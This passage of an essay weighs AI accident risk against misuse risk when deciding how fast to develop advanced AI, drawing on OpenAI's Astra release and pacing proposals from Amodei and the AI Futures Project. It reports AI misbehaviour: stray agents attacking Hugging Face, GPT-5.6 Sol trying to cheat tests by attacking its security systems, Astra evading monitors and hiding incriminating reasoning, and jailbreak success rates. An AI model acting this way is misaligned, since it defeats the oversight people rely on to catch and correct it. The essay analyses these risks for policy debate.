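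Misuse matters more when the accident risk is lower. If the accident risk at full speed is 5 per cent and the same pause removes the same share of the hazard, the break-even chance of misuse during the extra year falls to 4.4 per cent. That is still far above the 0.2 per cent in the earlier illustration, though a year in which AI could already do most software engineering might be unusually dangerous.

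### What AI researchers think about the pace

Gan notes that other estimates of the danger are much lower than 75 per cent. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues found medians of 5 to 10 per cent among AI researchers. In the two-risk formula, a lower accident risk shortens the best delay, but a risk of 5 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year would still justify waiting about nine years if the misuse hazard stayed at 0.2 per cent, and about two and a half years if it grew by 30 per cent a year.

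Grace and colleagues also asked the researchers about the pace of AI progress, and the researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower would be better for humanity's future. Their answers are weak evidence about the trade-off between accidents and misuse, because a view about pace can depend on anything that AI might change. A researcher who wants faster progress may think accidents are unlikely or fear what malicious people will do in the meantime, but may also just want cures for diseases sooner.

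## Measures that need not trade one risk for the other

In the formulas that weigh accidents against misuse, only the arrival date varies. In practice, developers and governments can also change who uses a system, how well its makers guard it, and what defences exist when it appears. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI development is not a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says that whether somebody can build a biological weapon with a model depends on its developers' safeguards, and that whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developers train it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

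The person who set out the case for racing to build advanced AI out of fear of misuse made a similar point in 2023. They wrote that, apart from speed, most measures against misuse also work against accidents, including audits, licences, closed models, rules on computing power, and safeguards that are harder to get round. An auditor inside a company might find a model that deceives its supervisors, or a security hole that would let a spy copy the model. Fixing either would hardly change when advanced AI arrives.

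This is mostly right, but openness is a second point of conflict. Publishing how a model works helps outsiders find its faults, but it also helps imitators build their own models.

### Changing the order

The order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as the pace. For example, a country that has cheap solar panels before it builds its power stations will burn less coal, even if its economy grows just as fast. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) apply the same reasoning to other risks. They suggest looking at a range of technologies, delaying those that raise a particular risk and bringing forward those that lower it.

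They name three kinds of technology worth bringing forward. Defensive technologies, such as sensors that could detect an engineered pathogen, protect people from a danger. Safety technologies, such as better monitoring of AI agents, make the dangerous technology itself less harmful. Substitutes do the same useful job without the danger. For example, a chemical company that wants new enzymes might use a model trained without data on viruses.

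Suppose that from year 4 anyone can get an AI system that helps to make a pathogen, and that adequate defences exist from year 7. People then go three years without protection. If every technology arrives a year sooner, the dates become year 3 and year 6, and the gap is still three years. If only the defences arrive a year sooner, the gap falls to two years without advanced AI arriving any earlier.

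The example requires only that the defences come earlier, not that anybody suppress a technology for ever. This answers a worry raised in *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea, that steering technology is futile because somebody will eventually build whatever is feasible.

A more serious difficulty is knowing which technologies to favour. Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives, and they find that both are sometimes possible. In AI, the same improvement often makes a system both safer and more useful to people who misuse it. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 could not leave it to work alone, partly because it made up some of its findings. Training a model to report honestly should reduce accidents, but it would also have made those spies more productive.

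### What each measure does

The table compares five measures that developers or governments could take, assuming that nothing else changes.

| Measure | Accident risk | Misuse risk | Arrival of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow only the last stretch | Falls if developers use the time for safety | Rises, because the window is longer | Later |
| Restrict who may use dangerous capabilities | Falls a little, with fewer reckless users | Falls until followers catch up | Hardly changes |
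| Secure model weights | Falls, because thieves can't run the model carelessly | Falls | Hardly changes |
| Give defenders access first | Falls a little, because repaired systems also resist stray AI agents | Falls if defenders act in time | Hardly changes |
| Delay open-weight releases | Unclear: fewer reckless users, but fewer outside researchers | Falls if all the leading open developers wait | Perhaps slightly later |

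Slowing the last stretch is the only measure here that clearly trades one risk for the other, and how much it trades depends on how long the slowdown lasts. OpenAI tried a very short slowdown in August 2026. It stopped some training for two weeks and held back one large run until 28 August while it isolated its training systems better and tightened its alignment standards. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence of how well its upcoming model Astra could attack computers had made its work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent.

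With a one-year misuse window and a four-month follower lag, malicious users of freely available models have eight months. If a pause delays advanced AI by its full length, a two-week pause would give them about eight and a half months, and a two-year pause would give them 32.

Other measures can cancel this increase if they lengthen the follower lag by as much as the slowdown lengthens the window. Restricting access, guarding weights and delaying open releases can all lengthen the lag.

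A thief who copies a model's weights, which are its trained parameters, has no lag behind the developer. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stronger protection and encryption for Astra's weights, isolated test environments, and limits on the networks and tools the model could reach. Some of these controls, such as a test environment with no route to the internet, make it harder both for a spy to steal the model and for the model to get out by itself. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements, which delayed some of its work. However, guarding weights doesn't stop a rival from training its own model on the leading model's answers or working out the same methods independently.

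Giving defenders early access helps them use the lag better, though it doesn't lengthen it. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives organisations access to its models for security work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, the company split the programme in August into Daybreak Blue, which offers general models to a wider group for tasks such as responding to attacks, and Daybreak Red, which offers specialised models for finding flaws. An engineer at the security company Illumio told ITPro that Blue solves the access problem that had left Hugging Face's staff unable to use leading models during the July attack. That attack came from stray AI agents that no criminal was directing, so early access for defenders can also limit the damage from accidents.

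A delay to open-weight releases lasts only as long as the least patient developer waits. If three companies have equally capable models and two wait a year before publishing the weights, the third can still give everyone the same capabilities by publishing tomorrow.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how a company can sell a model while withholding one of its abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the model reached the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one expert test, it took control of a computer after the web browser opened a single file.

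OpenAI staged access to GPT-6 Astra and to its hacking ability separately. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to a limited set of Daybreak organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow within days. The advanced cyber functions went to a small group of testers, and Daybreak Blue was to follow later. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced cyber work, including writing the harmless demonstration attacks that security researchers use to prove a flaw is real.

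Refusals alone are a weak barrier. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had the remaining 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI adds further layers, including automatic checks on conversations and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, so the real chance should be lower.

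Limiting customers doesn't prevent accidents inside the company, and OpenAI treats the two dangers as separate pathways to the same harm. It used the Hugging Face incident to design a test in which models faced extremely hard hacking exercises and could cheat by attacking the security systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of these tests and Astra in none. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the original break-in. If so, the same protections can work against both criminals and stray agents, provided a company also applies them to its own experiments.

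Some of the protection against accidents got weaker, though. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Astra misbehaved less than its predecessor in most tests, but OpenAI would have a harder time catching any misbehavior.

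Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that the restrictions stop some government agencies and businesses from repairing weaknesses that attackers could use. OpenAI also warned that its monitors might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. It delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks, which is short compared with the years that people usually argue about. The safeguards help only until somebody publishes an equally capable model without them.

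### Two plans for slowing down

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed a much longer delay. The group recommends, but does not predict, that the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence until 2040, which in its scenario would otherwise arrive in 2030. Axios' *First look* describes a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries advance over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, wants AI companies to be open about everything except their model weights, so that outsiders can check their work.

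Axios lists loss of control, unprepared governments, concentrated power and mass unemployment as reasons for the delay. It omits attacks by small groups, which matter for a plan of this length. Suppose the misuse window opened in 2026 and closes when superintelligence arrives. With a four-month follower lag, malicious users have 44 months if it closes in 2030 and 164 if it closes in 2040. Keeping them at 44 months with a 2040 arrival would require a lag of more than ten years. Better defences, or an agreement that slowed the followers too, could make up for part of the difference.

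The Effective Altruism Forum response *total research transparency would be nice* calls sharing all AI research the plan's main mechanism. Governments that can see each other's research have less reason to fear a secret breakthrough, and safety researchers everywhere can look for mistakes. But if the methods also reach the public, anyone with enough computing power can use them, even if the model weights stay secret. The plan therefore seems to depend on controlling computing power to keep misuse low.

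The AI Futures Project, as summarised by Gan, also lists four ways a government could slow a single company. It could pause work on capabilities and leave all computing power to customers. It could reserve minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, which would leave 5 per cent for everything else. It could make companies do AI research with models that are nine months old. Or it could cap the existential risk each company creates, for example at 1 per cent a month.

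These options affect misuse differently. Giving all computing power to customers stops new dangerous abilities from appearing but lets more people use the existing ones. A nine-month lag on research models slows development without increasing the supply to customers. The monthly cap could include misuse if the assessors count it, but it doesn't limit the total risk. A company that stayed exactly at 1 per cent a month would create a 17 per cent risk over 18 months and 70 per cent over ten years. Slow development would need a lower cap, or one that falls over time. Gan tests a fixed cap together with a deadline and finds that a regulator can guarantee both only if it can count on safety research reaching some minimum productivity.

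Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for something more modest in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted to slow down because AI systems had begun to speed up AI research and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both reasons mainly concern accidents, although he lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of AI.

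He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. The case for slowing only the last stretch is that today's models are far more useful to study, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. In November he added an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still opposed stopping development altogether, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and careful developers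 can build it safely.

To limit misuse, Amodei relies on developers' safeguards and on the hope that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. That hope is a milder form of M3. Safeguards work for a model that stays on its developer's computers, but anyone can remove them from an open-weight model. He also wants to slow rivals. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, protection against theft, and action against companies that train on a leading model's answers without permission. These measures would probably lengthen the follower lag, so his plan needs them to control misuse as well as to preserve America's lead.

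### The case against

President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, attacked Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. Both objections are about who leads in AI, not whether a delay would help terrorists. The White House has nevertheless accepted some safety measures. Amodei says it set up an incident hotline with China and advocated steps like the embedded evaluators he proposes in its Accord on Super Intelligence.

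Some critics think Amodei exaggerates what America would lose if China moved ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy, alliances and engineers matter too. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make these irrelevant, it isn't obvious that the American government would still control it.

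People who favour open AI worry instead that slowing down could leave a few companies and officials with knowledge nobody else can check. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the parts of the AI Futures plan that would let the public use capable systems and understand how companies train them. It argues that people won't be able to make sense of AI without open, reproducible science. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this view, because the company's staff turned to open-weight models when they couldn't use the leading closed ones.

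This is a good argument against permanent secrecy but a weaker one against a delay of a few months, since researchers would still get the models and defenders could have private access in the meantime. But anyone who proposes such a delay has to decide who counts as a defender, and may leave out a small company under attack.

Delaying AI also leads to deaths if AI would have cured diseases, as Amodei acknowledges. His father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Restricting one dangerous ability avoids most of this harm, because a hospital can still use a medical model that is blocked from carrying out cyberattacks.

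Others accept the need to slow down but don't trust the companies to do it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A leading company that sets the industry's pace can also protect its own position. In December, thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that AI companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubted that required risk reports would restrain a company determined to game them.

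The AI Futures plan has political problems of its own. One reader of its announcement objected that it assumes politicians will see AI and relations with China as a single problem by 2028, and that it omits the possibility of Washington taking over the companies. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the agreement contains no procedures for making decisions. Kokotajlo responds to such doubts that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to people who probably won't listen.

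### Followers who do not slow down

If the leaders alone slow down, followers will narrow the gap. This would increase misuse because dangerous abilities would become freely available sooner after the leaders reached them, giving defenders less warning. It could also increase accidents if the followers took the lead and were less careful.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The rival would cover in a year what the leader covers in four to eight months, so it moves at a third to two-thirds of the leader's speed. Let ℓ be the lead in months, v the rival's speed as a fraction of the leader's old speed, and g the leader's new speed on the same scale. If g is at least v, the leader's lead doesn't shrink. Otherwise it lasts ℓ/(v − g) months.

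For example, a leader with a six-month lead and a rival moving at half its speed could slow to half speed without being overtaken. If it slowed to a quarter of its old speed, the rival would catch up after 24 months. A delay from 2030 to 2040 that began in 2026 would spread four years of progress over fourteen, so the leader would move at about 29 per cent of its old speed and the rival would catch up after about 28 months. One country may therefore be able to slow down modestly on its own, but it could not delay for as long as the AI Futures Project wants and keep its lead unless the rival slowed too.

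The speeds are uncertain and could change. A follower that mostly copies will slow down when there is less to copy, and one with its own methods may speed up once it gets more chips. The calculation also treats the leading country as a single developer. OpenAI and Anthropic are so close that neither can slow down much alone without falling behind the other. Amodei's second step is supposed to solve this, but he admits that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs the government's support.

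One reply to the objection is to combine a slowdown with limits on what followers can obtain. Thezvi supports three bills in Congress on chip exports and chip security, and thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei suggests. Chip controls would slow a Chinese rival, but they wouldn't remove dangerous models that are already public and would do little to limit abilities that need only modest computing power.

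The other reply is an agreement between states. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that countries halt dangerous advances, keep existing uses of AI, and verify that others do the same. They count misuse by malicious actors among the dangers. Such an agreement could reduce misuse more than any American rule, because Chinese companies have published several of the strongest open-weight models. To do so, it would have to cover the release of models as well as their development.

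States would still worry about cheating, and how much a cheat could gain depends on what the others have given up. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant considered a secret project with 100,000 AI processors, which would gain little strategic advantage while other countries were still advancing slowly but might gain a lot if those countries had dismantled their chip industries. Countries that slowed down rather than stopped would also have more capable systems to defend themselves against whoever cheated.
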